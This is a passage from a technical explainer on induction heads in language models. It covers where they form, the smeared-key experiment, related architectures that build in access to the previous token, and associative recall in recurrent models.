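In the full-scale models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads formed in the first half of the layers. All of these models have MLPs, but they also have more heads and wider residual streams, some of their heads can attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens, and they were trained on an improved version of the data. The earlier position therefore can't be attributed to the MLPs alone.

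Yin and Steinhardt found a similar pattern in their 12 models, which have 6 to 48 layers. The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly in the early-middle layers, and the function-vector heads were slightly deeper. The two groups overlapped little at the end of training, but many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early and then fell as their function-vector scores increased, and the researchers never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. A map of induction heads in a finished model therefore leaves out some heads that performed induction earlier in training.

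Changing the attention layer might also affect where induction heads form. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, studied a 114-million-parameter model with 24 layers and multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. Each attention layer compresses the 512 numbers at each position to 128, and all eight heads build their values and most of each key from this compressed version. Positional information bypasses the compression through a small rotary part of each key.

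All five induction heads the researchers detected were in layer 12 (counting from zero), just past the middle of the model. They suggest that the shared compression makes the heads more likely to be in the same layer, because an induction head's keys and values must both come from the same compressed vector. They say that Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, found induction heads spread over several layers in models with ordinary attention. But in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, which had no compression, induction heads were also concentrated in one layer, the last.

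The evidence for this effect is also weak in other ways. The researchers trained one model from one random start and had no matching model with standard attention, as they acknowledge. They measured the heads on short children's stories instead of repeated random tokens, so the test does not cleanly separate induction from cruder copying. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25 on attention to the expected token, while the strongest previous-token heads scored above 0.94. The study shows that a model with compressed keys and values can still develop heads that behave somewhat like induction heads, but it does not establish that compression determines their location.

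### How the parts form in attention-only models

Small attention-only models let researchers control parts of the circuit during training, which is much harder in a full-scale model. Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, fixing one part of the computation at its ideal result from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest. If the abrupt drop in loss disappears, the clamped part helped cause it.

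They identified three parts that the model has to learn:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the attended label to the output

Each part improves fairly smoothly when the other two are clamped. The abrupt change comes from their interaction. A toy model whose output is the product of three learned quantities illustrates this. While all three are near zero, improving one hardly changes the product, so learning is slow. As they grow, each makes the others more useful, and the loss falls quickly. In the real model, the drop took about 200,000 training iterations with nothing clamped and about 75,000 with the first layer supplied in full.

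More classes of character in the data made matching slower to learn but did not affect copying, while more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* analyzes the same three parts of the circuit mathematically, in a simplified model that keeps the outputs of different layers separate. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the size of each input vector. The paper proves that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways if they all start at zero and the data have no preferred direction. Only three of these became large in the experiments, one for each part. Training only those three produced nearly the same learning curve, and the circuit formed slightly sooner.

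The paper also derives how long the circuit takes to form when each sequence contains N item-label pairs:

1. **Copying forms first**, after a time proportional to N. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole context, so its output contains the correct label with a weight of about 1/N. This is enough for the output layer to start learning to copy.
2. **Matching forms next**, after a time proportional to N². The second layer has to match the query against a previous item that the untrained first layer has also diluted to about 1/N, so the signal is of order 1/N².
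3. **Attention to the previous token forms last**, also after a time proportional to N². Once the other two parts work, a sharper first layer reduces the loss directly, so the head learns quickly.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that only the three parameters can change, that all the input vectors are perpendicular, and that the query always refers to the last pair.

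The order is different in language models. In Li's Pythia snapshots, the main previous-token head formed before the rest of the circuit, probably because the previous token is useful in ordinary text even without induction. The last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone, and an MLP can combine them. In the item-label task, the labels are random, so information about the previous item is useless until the model can also retrieve and copy a label. The simplified task is limited because it removes other uses for the same heads that may influence when they form.

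### Whether MLPs affect when induction heads form

Olsson et al., Singh et al., Yin and Steinhardt, and Wang et al. do not report a comparison of when induction heads form in models with and without MLPs. Olsson et al. give one range for the timing of the phase change in their small models, covering those with and without MLPs. Their frequent snapshots could reveal a large difference in timing, but a single run of each model could not establish a small one.

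Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia results cover only models with MLPs. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven models, which ranged from 6 layers and 70 million parameters to 32 layers and 6.9 billion. Function-vector heads appeared later, at around step 16,000. Depth and size made no obvious difference to when induction heads formed, but the researchers examined only eight snapshots of each model, so they could have missed moderate differences.

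An MLP could plausibly speed up or delay the formation of induction heads. Wang and colleagues analysed a two-layer model without MLPs that had to learn both a fixed rule based on the last few tokens and an induction rule. It learned part of the fixed rule first, then plateaued until the induction head emerged abruptly. The timing depended partly on how much each rule contributed to the task. An MLP that learned fixed statistics faster might bring the model to the plateau sooner. But if it could also memorise answers that the model would otherwise have to find in the context, an induction head would improve predictions less and might form later.

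## The smeared-key change that gives one-layer models induction

Changing the attention layer of a one-layer model can make up for the missing second attention layer, but adding an MLP cannot. In the "smeared key" models of Olsson and colleagues, the key at each position contains some of the previous token's key as well as its own. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, which none of their ordinary one-layer models did.

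### The formula

An ordinary head computes the key kⱼ from the residual stream at position j alone. A smeared-key head replaces it with

k̂ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, where s = σ(α)

Each head learns a single number α during training, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The head behaves like an ordinary head when s is close to 1, but as s approaches 0, each position's key becomes almost entirely the key of the token before it. The first token in the context has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. Queries and values are unchanged, and a layer with 12 heads gains only 12 parameters.

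The score for attending from position i to position j becomes

s·(qᵢ · kⱼ) + (1 − s)·(qᵢ · kⱼ₋₁)

The second term compares the current token with the token just before position j. Induction needs this comparison, which an ordinary single layer cannot make.

### A worked example

This example uses the sequence X A B C A again, with token embeddings that have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each token's query and key both equal its embedding, and the score is ten times the dot product of query and key. The last token is A, so a position's score is 10s if it holds A and 10(1 − s) if it comes right after A. The table shows the attention from position 5 for two values of s.

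| Position | Token | Smeared key | Score at s = 0.1 | Attention at s = 0.1 | Score at s = 0.5 | Attention at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | A | sA + (1 − s)X | 1 | 0.03% | 5 | 33.2% |
| 3 | B | sB + (1 − s)A | 9 | 99.9% | 5 | 33.2% |
| 4 | C | sC + (1 − s)B | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | A | sA + (1 − s)C | 1 | 0.03% | 5 | 33.2% |

At s = 0.1, the head attends almost entirely to B, so it can copy the right answer. At s = 0.5, it divides its attention equally among the first A, B and its own position. Its output then contains twice as much A as B, so a copying head would favour the wrong token.

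B's score exceeds each A's score by β(1 − 2s), where β is the scale of the scores (10 here). Any s below 0.5 therefore works if the scale is large enough, but no scale works if s is 0.5 or above. At s = 0.4, for example, B gets 78% of the attention with a scale of 10 and 99.5% with a scale of 30.

The cut-off at 0.5 exists because the head computes both parts of the key with the same matrix. A query for A matches both a position that holds A and a position that follows A, and the two scores differ only through the weights s and 1 − s. The two-layer circuit doesn't have this problem, because its previous-token head can write information about the previous token into a separate part of the residual stream.

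The shared matrix causes a small error when a token repeats immediately. In the sequence X A A B C A, both A and B have followed an A, so an ideal induction head would divide its attention equally between the second A and B. With s = 0.1, the second A scores 10, because both parts of its key match, and B scores 9, so the head gives them 73% and 27% of its attention.

The unchanged first key causes a larger error. If a context begins A B C A, the first A has nothing before it, so it keeps its full key and scores 10 against B's 9. The head then puts 73% of its attention on the first A, which it should ignore. Lowering s to zero only reduces this to 50%. A start marker solves the problem because it takes the unchanged key, and no later token needs to match it.

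### What the head still has to learn

Smearing the keys supplies the association step by putting the previous token's identity in every key from the start of training. This requires neither a previous-token head nor a positional encoding that lets a head find the previous position.

A model with smeared keys still has to learn the retrieval step. With random weights, a head with s = 0.1 doesn't attend to anything in particular. Training has to produce a QK circuit that gives high scores to identical tokens and an OV circuit that raises the logit of the attended token. It also has to move s below 0.5 if s doesn't start there.

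This should be faster than learning the full circuit. An untrained previous-token head dilutes the mark by averaging over the context, which is one reason the formation time derived in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs. A smeared key avoids this dilution, so the matching step should take a time closer to proportional to the number of pairs, although that paper did not analyse smeared keys.

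### The experiment and its predictions

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main cause of the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and models with more layers might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, they expected part of the improvement to move earlier in training and the rest to stay where it was.

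The experiment used a one-layer and a two-layer model with smeared keys, and an ordinary control model for each with the same proportions and training. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, but its control did not. Both two-layer models went through it, and the one with smeared keys did so earlier.

This is stronger evidence than the layer sweep, because each smeared-key model differs from its control by only one number per head.

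### Induction as the minimal mechanism

Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning in transformers. A second attention layer makes many new computations possible, and any of them might have caused the increase. Smeared keys add only access to the previous token, and this was enough to produce the increase in the one-layer model.

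The result also weakens the rival explanation that the jump comes from models learning to compose layers in general. A model with one attention layer has no second one to compose it with, so composition between attention layers can't be necessary for the jump, although it may still contribute in ordinary models.

Barez and colleagues value the experiment because smeared keys change whether and when the induction circuit can form, which tests more directly whether forming the circuit gives the model its ability. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point in training. Barez and colleagues compare the experiment to a forked run, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times and vary a single factor. But the smeared-key models had the altered keys from the start of training, so the comparison covers the whole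 run.

### How far the result extends

Olsson and colleagues trained each of the four models once. Having only one run matters less for the one-layer comparison, because an ordinary one-layer model cannot form the circuit whatever its random starting weights. The earlier timing in the two-layer model is less certain. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that when models are retrained with different random seeds, capabilities usually emerge at similar stages, but some runs differ substantially.

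The paper's main text claims that induction heads form earlier with smeared keys in "two-layer and larger models", but its model descriptions list smeared keys only for one- and two-layer models. Barez and colleagues likewise write that the transition moves earlier in "deeper models". Both statements are based on a single pair of two-layer models.

The researchers rate this argument as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They point out that induction heads may explain only part of in-context learning in a large model, and that the mechanism behind it could change later in training. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt found in larger models strengthen this concern.

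The most important objection is that a smeared key, because it depends on two tokens, can also help with predictions that don't involve a repeated prefix. If a news article mentions "Mr Okafor" and the current token is "said", a smeared-key head could learn to attend from "said" to any token that follows "Mr" and copy it. An ordinary head can do this only for names it has learned to recognise as names. The smeared-key head's copying would improve predictions late in the context, and so the in-context learning score, but it isn't induction because "said" did not come before "Okafor" earlier in the article.

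In the two-layer model, second-layer keys also mix in what the first layer wrote at the previous position. If a first-layer head has marked that position with the token before it, the second layer can match two preceding tokens at once. Part of the earlier improvement could come from this matching.

Another control would help separate these possibilities. A model could mix each key with the key from two positions back, which would add the same number of parameters and also make keys depend on two tokens, but would not include the immediately preceding token. If that model had no phase change, the jump would depend specifically on access to the previous token. Even this control would not separate induction from other uses of the previous token, as in the "Mr Okafor" example. Olsson and colleagues compared their models only with ordinary ones.

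### Smeared keys on repeated blocks of letters

An experimenter on an online forum reported reusing smeared keys in a small experiment. The training sequences were random blocks of six letters, each repeated four times, and the attention-only models had between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. On new sequences, a one-layer model with smeared keys had a loss of 1.24, slightly better than the 1.40 of an ordinary two-layer model. Neither model came close to solving the task, since a model that got everything right except the unpredictable letters of the first block would have a loss of about 0.7 to 0.8.

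These losses don't show that either model learned induction. Since every block has six letters, the next letter is always the same as the one five places back, and a head can copy it by position without matching any letters. The experimenter concluded from the attention patterns that two heads in the smeared-key model were copying by position.

A further test used sequences absent from the models' training data. Each began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, then repeated one of them twice. An induction head would correctly predict nearly every letter of either continuation, because almost every letter appears earlier in the sequence, followed by the same next letter.

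| Model | Loss when the first block repeats | Loss when the second block repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, smeared keys | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two layers, ordinary keys | 0.73 | 6.42 |

The two-layer model failed badly when the second block repeated, so it had probably learned to copy from the start of the sequence regardless of the current letter. The smeared-key model did fairly well whichever block repeated, as an induction head would. A rule that only copied the letter five places back would have given the wrong letter for the first six positions when the first block repeated, so the model probably also matched letters to some extent. The experiment shows that two models with similar losses can use different algorithms, but it's too small to count as a replication of the original result.

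### Shifting values as well as keys

The closest relative of the smeared key is a method from the AI company Baichuan. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mix the values as well as the keys:

- k̂ⱼ = α₁kⱼ + α₂kⱼ₋₁
- v̂ⱼ = β₁vⱼ + β₂vⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own four weights. At the start of training, α₁ and β₁ are random numbers between 0 and 1, α₂ is 1 − α₁, and β₂ is 1 − β₁. Training can then change all four freely, whereas the sigmoid in a smeared key keeps its two weights between 0 and 1.

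An induction head corresponds to α₁ = 0 and β₁ = 1, so its key comes from the previous token and its value from the current one. The head must also learn the value mixture, because with β₁ = 0.5 it would copy equal amounts of A and B after finding the right position. Random initialization helps because one head in four begins with α₁ below 0.5 and β₁ above 0.5. A layer with many heads will therefore usually contain some already close to the right mixture.

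Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer with one head can represent the ideal induction head exactly, assuming unlimited numerical precision. The two-layer construction of Wang and colleagues only approximates it and needs vectors twice as wide to make room for the mark. With a mixed key, the mark exists only inside the attention calculation, so it takes up no space in the residual stream.

The researchers tested the method on random sequences in which a given token is always followed by the same token. They used a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and a Llama-style architecture with about 20 million parameters outside the embeddings. An ordinary one-layer model struggled to learn the task. A one-layer model with mixed keys and values learned it perfectly, as did an ordinary two-layer model, but the mixed model learned it much faster with half as many parameters. Ordinary four-layer models learned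 no faster than two-layer ones, so extra depth did not substitute for direct access to the previous token. At a width of eight dimensions, the ordinary two-layer model did far worse than the mixed one-layer model.

These results reproduce the main smeared-key finding in a different architecture and on a task that tests induction directly. Mixing in the previous token again lets a single attention layer perform induction. The results also support the idea that the association step is what slows the formation of induction heads in ordinary models.

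In another of their experiments, the models had to memorise a fixed third token for each of about 200 random pairs of tokens. Mixed keys and values neither helped nor hurt at any of three model sizes, so the benefit doesn't extend to every task that involves the previous token. But this task requires memorising facts during training, so the result is only weak evidence about ways of using the context other than induction, such as copying a name that follows a title.

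Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters from scratch, and report better performance or faster convergence in models ranging from toy size to more than 10 billion parameters. They used private data and general benchmarks of language and knowledge. Any circuit that benefits from the previous token could improve scores on these benchmarks, so a gain doesn't show that induction heads formed earlier in the large models.

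### A version that subtracts the previous token

A more recent proposal changes the queries too. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, adds to each query and each key a multiple γ of its difference from the previous one, which turns the key into

k̂ⱼ = (1 + γ)kⱼ − γkⱼ₋₁

Maitra tested this on associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and must return the value of a queried key. A one-layer model with smeared keys reached 83.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one-layer model scored 1.2%, which is chance. The best value of γ fell with the number of layers N, roughly as 4.17 × N^(−0.74), from about 4.2 with one layer to about 1.5 with four. This would make sense if deeper models can get the previous token by composing layers and so depend less on the change.

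The preprint's explanation of the result is less convincing. It relies on a term in the score that compares the token before the current one with the token before position j. That term is large when the same token came before both copies of A, which draws attention to the earlier A, but an induction head has to attend to the token after it. The score also includes the comparison that induction needs, between the current token and the token before position j, but with a negative sign. A head could still use it by learning to give identical tokens a negative score. Accuracy on recall alone doesn't identify the mechanism, so checking whether Maitra's trained model does this would require measuring where its heads attend, for example with the prefix-matching score.

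## Other layers with the previous token built in

Smeared keys are one of several ways to give each position direct access to the token before it. Developers adopted most of the others because they improved language models overall.

### RWKV's token shift

RWKV is a recurrent language model. It reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to all earlier tokens. It still computes keys and values, along with a third vector, the receptance, which acts as a gate on the layer's output. According to *RWKV* (2023), all three come from a mixture of the layer's input at the current position and at the previous one. For the key, this is

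kⱼ = W_K(μ_K ⊙ xⱼ + (1 − μ_K) ⊙ xⱼ₋₁)

Here ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and μ_K is a vector with one learned number for each dimension. The value and the receptance have their own mixing numbers, and so do the two inputs of RWKV's counterpart to the MLP. RWKV-7 uses the same rule to compute the inputs to six projections, according to *HART* (2026), which describes a time-series model that combines attention with RWKV-7 layers.

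Induction needs the key to come from the previous token (μ_K near 0) and the value to come mostly from the current token. Unlike a smeared key, the token shift mixes each dimension separately before the projection, so W_K can read the current token from some dimensions and the previous token from others. According to *Eagle and Finch* (2024), this is why RWKV can form induction heads in a single layer. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) describes the purpose of the shift in the same way. RWKV-6 made the mixture depend on the input, but RWKV-7 went back to the simple version.

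The shift supplies only the association step, and the first version of RWKV is poorly suited to retrieval. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) rewrites the RWKV layer as a form of attention. In each dimension, the weight on an earlier position j is proportional to e^(kⱼ − (i − 1 − j)w), where w is a learned rate of decay. The formula has no query, so the current token does not affect which earlier positions get weight. It acts only through the receptance, which scales each dimension of the result.

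Such a layer could still perform induction if it were wide enough. It could reserve a group of dimensions for each possible token A, use that group to average only the tokens that followed an A, and open the group's gate only when the current token is A. If each group used 16 binary digits to identify the copied token, a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 800,000 dimensions. That is far more than any ordinary layer has, though a more efficient encoding might need fewer.

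Later versions of RWKV remove this obstacle by storing values in a matrix and looking them up by key. At each step, RWKV-7 decays the matrix, removes part of the old value stored under the current key and adds part of the new one. According to the formulas, this and the token shift mean that a single layer can do both steps of induction, but that doesn't show that trained RWKV layers do so.

### Short convolutions and Canon layers

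A short convolution extends the same idea to a few more tokens. *Primer* (2021) describes a transformer in which a convolution of width three follows the query, key and value projections. The key becomes

k̂ⱼ = a₀ ⊙ kⱼ + a₁ ⊙ kⱼ₋₁ + a₂ ⊙ kⱼ₋₂

and the queries and values have their own weights. One layer can then perform induction if a₁ dominates in the keys while the current token dominates in the queries and values.

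Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested such mixing more systematically with what he calls Canon layers. A Canon layer replaces the vector hⱼ at each position with

hⱼ + w₀ ⊙ hⱼ + w₁ ⊙ hⱼ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hⱼ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hⱼ₋₃

A transformer layer can mix in the previous token at four places: before attention (A), after the query, key and value projections (B), before the MLP (C) or inside it (D). At A, all three projections take the same mixture as input, while at B the output of each is mixed separately. At C and D, the mixing happens after attention, so it can't help the keys in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model it can feed into the next layer's keys.

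The weights must differ between dimensions. If every dimension used the same weights, say 1 for the current token and 0.4 for the previous one, a query for A would score the earlier A higher than the token after it, just as a smeared key does when s is above 0.5. Allen-Zhu found that uniform weights can make a model worse. Fixed random weights that vary by dimension helped considerably. They place the previous token in a different direction from the current one, so the key matrix can pick it out. Information about the previous token is therefore available at each position from the first step of training.

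The study includes a small test of what this does for a single layer. The models had to copy sequences of 500 tokens.

| Model | Width needed for the copying task |
|---|---|
| One layer, rotary encoding | at least 128 |
| Two layers, rotary encoding | 16 |
| One layer, rotary encoding and Canon | 16 |

At a larger width, the ordinary one-layer model can do the search in its MLP, as Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky noted. The Canon model needed no more width than the two-layer model, which suggests that the convolution replaced the missing attention layer. However, the test measured accuracy, not where the heads attended.

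In deeper models, the benefit for simple recall can disappear. Allen-Zhu trained models to follow chains of links given in the context, where one hop is ordinary recall and each further hop repeats it. In some settings, Canon layers greatly improved the learning curves for 2 to 16 hops but barely changed the curve for one hop. Eight ordinary layers apparently learn one-hop recall quickly enough without Canon layers. Xu and colleagues found that shifted keys and values sped up learning on an induction task in very shallow models, but that speedup may not extend to deeper ones.

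Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain, so most of it did not come from marking tokens at the bottom of the network. Allen-Zhu attributes the rest to faster learning of multi-step computations, because a direct link between neighbouring positions gives the training signal a short path back to earlier tokens.

Canon layers also reduced the need for positional encoding. Transformers with no positional encoding scored near zero on the synthetic tasks, but adding Canon layers let them match rotary models with Canon layers on most of these tasks. This fits the view that positional encodings serve in large part to locate nearby tokens, which a convolution can do without them.

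### Canon layers in larger language models

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained Llama-style models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, with and without Canon layers, each at its two best learning rates. Canon layers improved every summary measure in all four combinations of model size and training length. At 8 billion parameters, perplexity on WikiText fell from 9.60 to 9.19, or about 0.04 nats of loss, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 60.6% to 62.4%. The Canon model reached a given MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens. The Canon models also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison measures both changes together.

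The convolutions add only about 0.1% to the parameter count, and an optimised implementation makes each training step 2.1% to 3.3% slower. Two much larger models have since used short convolutions. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model applies them to keys.

A better benchmark score is weak evidence of induction, because local mixing improves many predictions but cannot make up for a weak retrieval step. In the same runs, several linear models, which compress the context into a fixed-size state, matched or beat the transformers on an average of 13 standard benchmarks when given Canon layers. Yet every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size at retrieving a birth year stated within 500 tokens of background text.

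### Heads hard-wired to match n-grams

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, went further and built the whole attention pattern into the model. They first studied what an ordinary transformer learned. Each training sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated artificial language, and the model had to predict further symbols in the same language. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the last two tokens, so it was an induction head that matched two tokens instead of one.

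The hard-wired version, an n-gram head, gives equal weight to every position j that satisfies

tⱼ₋₁ = tᵢ, tⱼ₋₂ = tᵢ₋₁, and so on for n tokens

and zero weight elsewhere. With n = 1, this is the ideal induction pattern. The head has no queries or keys to learn, because it compares the tokens themselves. Training adjusts only the two matrices that combine the copied vector with the current one. One such layer performs the association and retrieval steps by construction, from the start of training.

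The researchers inserted these heads into two linear-time recurrent models, RetNet and GLA, and trained them on 2,500 examples. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true next-symbol distributions (0 is perfect) and the share of top predictions that are valid in the language.

| Heads added | RetNet distance | RetNet accuracy | GLA distance | GLA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.800 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
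| n = 1 | 0.310 | 0.814 | 0.302 | 0.819 |
| n = 1 and 2 | 0.229 | 0.925 | 0.211 | 0.929 |
| n = 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217 | 0.940 | 0.207 | 0.946 |

An ordinary transformer scored 0.203 and 0.926. Plain induction halved GLA's error but reduced RetNet's much less, and both needed two-token matches to come close to the transformer.

The heads also helped on natural text. In models with 340 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, n-gram heads of all three lengths lowered GLA's perplexity from 15.65 to 15.24, while heads that matched only one token lowered it to 15.54. The transformer improved most, from 16.96 to 15.82, although it can learn such heads by itself. Either it had not learned them well at this scale or it benefited from having them earlier, and final perplexity does not show which.

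Akyürek and colleagues also report that one-layer versions of all ten architectures they tested, including RWKV, did no better than trivially on the artificial languages. This is some evidence against one-layer induction in trained RWKV models, since the table suggests that matching just one token should help. But the task also rewards longer matches, so it does not isolate single-token matching.

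### Memory Mosaics

The designs so far bring the previous token forward into the key. *Memory Mosaics* (Zhang, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result by moving the value instead. It replaces attention heads with memory units that store key-value pairs. In the simplest version, the key at position j comes from the token at j and the value comes from the token at j + 1. The current position has no value yet because the next token is unknown, so a unit searches only earlier positions. Each unit uses the same vector as query and key and has no positional encoding.

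On X A B C A, the unit has stored the pair (A, B) at position 2. At position 5, its key is A again, so it returns B. The unit also handles immediate repeats. After X A A B C A, it weights the two stored pairs with key A, (A, A) and (A, B), equally, which a smeared key cannot quite do.

Zhang and colleagues state that a single layer of these units is enough for the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues, for which a transformer needs two. The claim follows from the design, and one experiment demonstrates the behaviour. A one-layer network with 54 trainable parameters had to predict the positions of three moons whose orbital periods differed from each other and changed from sequence to sequence. With one memory unit, its error dropped sharply once the context covered a full cycle of all three moons together, because it could then find an earlier matching configuration and predict what had followed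 it. With three units, the network learned to track each moon separately, and its error was low once the context covered the longest single period. For periods of 4, 6 and 10 days, this reduces the context needed from 60 days to 10.

The evidence from language is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained Memory Mosaics and GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 18 blocks on simple children's stories. The Mosaics had slightly lower loss at small depths, but the advantage vanished in deeper models. The researchers attribute this to the Mosaic's ability to perform induction in one layer, which would make a Mosaic with n blocks behave like a transformer with n + 1 blocks.

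The loss could also be lower because the model memorises which token usually follows a given pair, without any induction. In the language models, the key is a leaky average, the current token plus a fraction λ of the average at the previous position. The Mosaic's replacement for the MLP also reads such an average, so even a single block can memorise these patterns.

Few units learn a λ suited to exact one-token matching. In one trained model with 12 units, λ ranged from 0.112 to 0.986, and nine units had values above 0.8. If all tokens have perpendicular vectors and only A repeats, then with λ = 0.112, the key for the current A has a similarity of 0.99 to the key at the earlier A and 0.11 to the key one position later. With λ = 0.9, the similarities are 0.19 and 0.17, so the unit barely distinguishes the two positions and instead matches whole stretches of recent text.

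Zhang and colleagues plot average attention by position but report no prefix-matching test, which would show how many units behave as induction heads. The Mosaics also beat every other architecture on Akyürek and colleagues' artificial languages, but those models had two, four or eight blocks.

### What the experiments measured

The designs differ in how closely anyone has tested them for induction.

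| Design | Where the neighbouring token enters | Support for one-layer induction |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV token shift | Key, value and gate | Argument from the formula |
| Convolution after the projections | Query, key and value | Argument from the formula |
| Canon layers | Input to attention, or query, key and value | Accuracy of a one-layer model on copying |
| Hard-wired n-gram heads | Attention pattern itself | True by construction |
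| Memory Mosaics | Value | Accuracy of a one-layer model on the moons; for text, only the loss |

The smeared-key experiment remains the most direct one on natural text.

### When the key and the value lie apart

A one-token shift works when B directly follows A, but many useful associations have something in between. In the sequence `A : B ; C : D ; A :`, the next token should be B. The current token is a colon, and both B and D came right after a colon, so a head with a one-token shift scores them equally. To prefer B, the key at B must contain the token two places back, and the query at the last colon must contain the token one place back. Separate convolutions of width three or four on queries and keys allow this in a single layer. RWKV's shift reaches back only one position, so it needs another layer to pass the information along.

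One Canon layer reaches three tokens back, and a wider window would still have a limit. The limit matters less in a deep network, because each additional Canon layer extends the reach and attention can cover the remaining distance. In Allen-Zhu's harder chain-following task, each link spanned 10 to 14 tokens. Standard transformers with rotary position embeddings failed completely, while models with Canon layers throughout reached high accuracy at 16 hops.

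Fixed weights also make a token's influence on the key depend on its distance. Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, give the example of "tom-and-jerry" written with and without extra hyphens. If each word and hyphen is a token and λ is 0.5, "tom" has a weight of 0.06 in the key at "jerry" with single hyphens and 0.004 with three hyphens in each gap, so the same phrase produces different keys.

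Their second version makes both λ and the weight of each new token depend on the token itself, so a hyphen can add almost nothing and let the earlier key pass through unchanged. They trained it at the scale of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked about one of many unrelated documents in a 32,000-token context, it scored 53.4%, compared with 41.1% for a transformer trained on the same data. It also sharpened its matching as the context grew and split its memory into near and distant parts, so the gain can't be credited to the token-dependent keys alone.

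## Recalling pairs from a fixed-size recurrent state

Attention heads and Memory Mosaics keep a key and a value for every earlier token, so they can search the whole context when the current token arrives. A recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size state. To predict B after the second A in the sequence X A B C A, it must have stored the link from A to B before anything in the text showed that A would return.

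### The state update

A linear state-space model processes a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on with two formulas:

h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

Here h is the state, y is the output, and A, B and C are learned matrices, not tokens. Early designs such as S4 use the same three matrices at every position. If the state starts empty, the output is

y_t = Σ_j C·A^(t−j)·B·x_j

where j runs from 1 to t. The weight on an earlier input depends only on its distance, t − j. Such a layer can return whatever token came five places back, but it cannot by itself favour the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, because that distance varies.

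Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed this restriction by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. They call the result a selective state-space model. The step size controls how much of the old state survives, since the decay factor is exp(ΔA) and the entries of A are negative. In the simplest case, with one number of state per channel, the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_{t−1} + g_t·x_t

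where the gate g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the new input. Older recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) network of 1997, have similar gates.

Gu and Dao tested what selection adds by having models reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random among filler in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. A model with S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy, and the same model with selective layers reached 97.0%.

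### Pairs as a sum of outer products

To perform induction, the state has to hold associations between keys and values. Linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax, shows how a fixed-size state can do this. Its state is a matrix S, and at each position the layer adds the outer product of a key and a value, which is a table of every number in the key multiplied by every number in the value:

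S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t·v_tᵀ

A query q then reads the state with

o_t = S_tᵀ·q_t = Σ_j v_j·(k_j · q_t)

The output is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. For induction, k_t has to come from the previous token and v_t from the current one. The short convolution in Mamba's layer can provide this shift.

If the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length one, a query equal to one key returns exactly the right value. But a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 perpendicular keys. Random keys of length one in that space have a typical dot product of about 1/√64, or 0.125, so a query returns the right value plus about an eighth of every other value, with random signs. If the values also point in unrelated directions, the total error from the other values is about half as long as the right value with 17 stored pairs and about equally long with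 65. Overlaps between keys affect ordinary attention much less because the softmax amplifies the difference between a full match and a partial one.

### Associative recall and the size of the state

The prefix-matching score measures where an attention head attends, so it does not apply to a model without attention weights. Researchers instead test recurrent models on associative recall. In `A 6 B 3 C 7 B`, the letters are keys and the digits are values, and the correct next token is 3. An induction head can solve this task because each value directly follows its key. The pairs are random in every sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the context. The researcher can choose how many pairs the model must store. In a common version, multi-query associative recall, the model must recall several of the values in turn.

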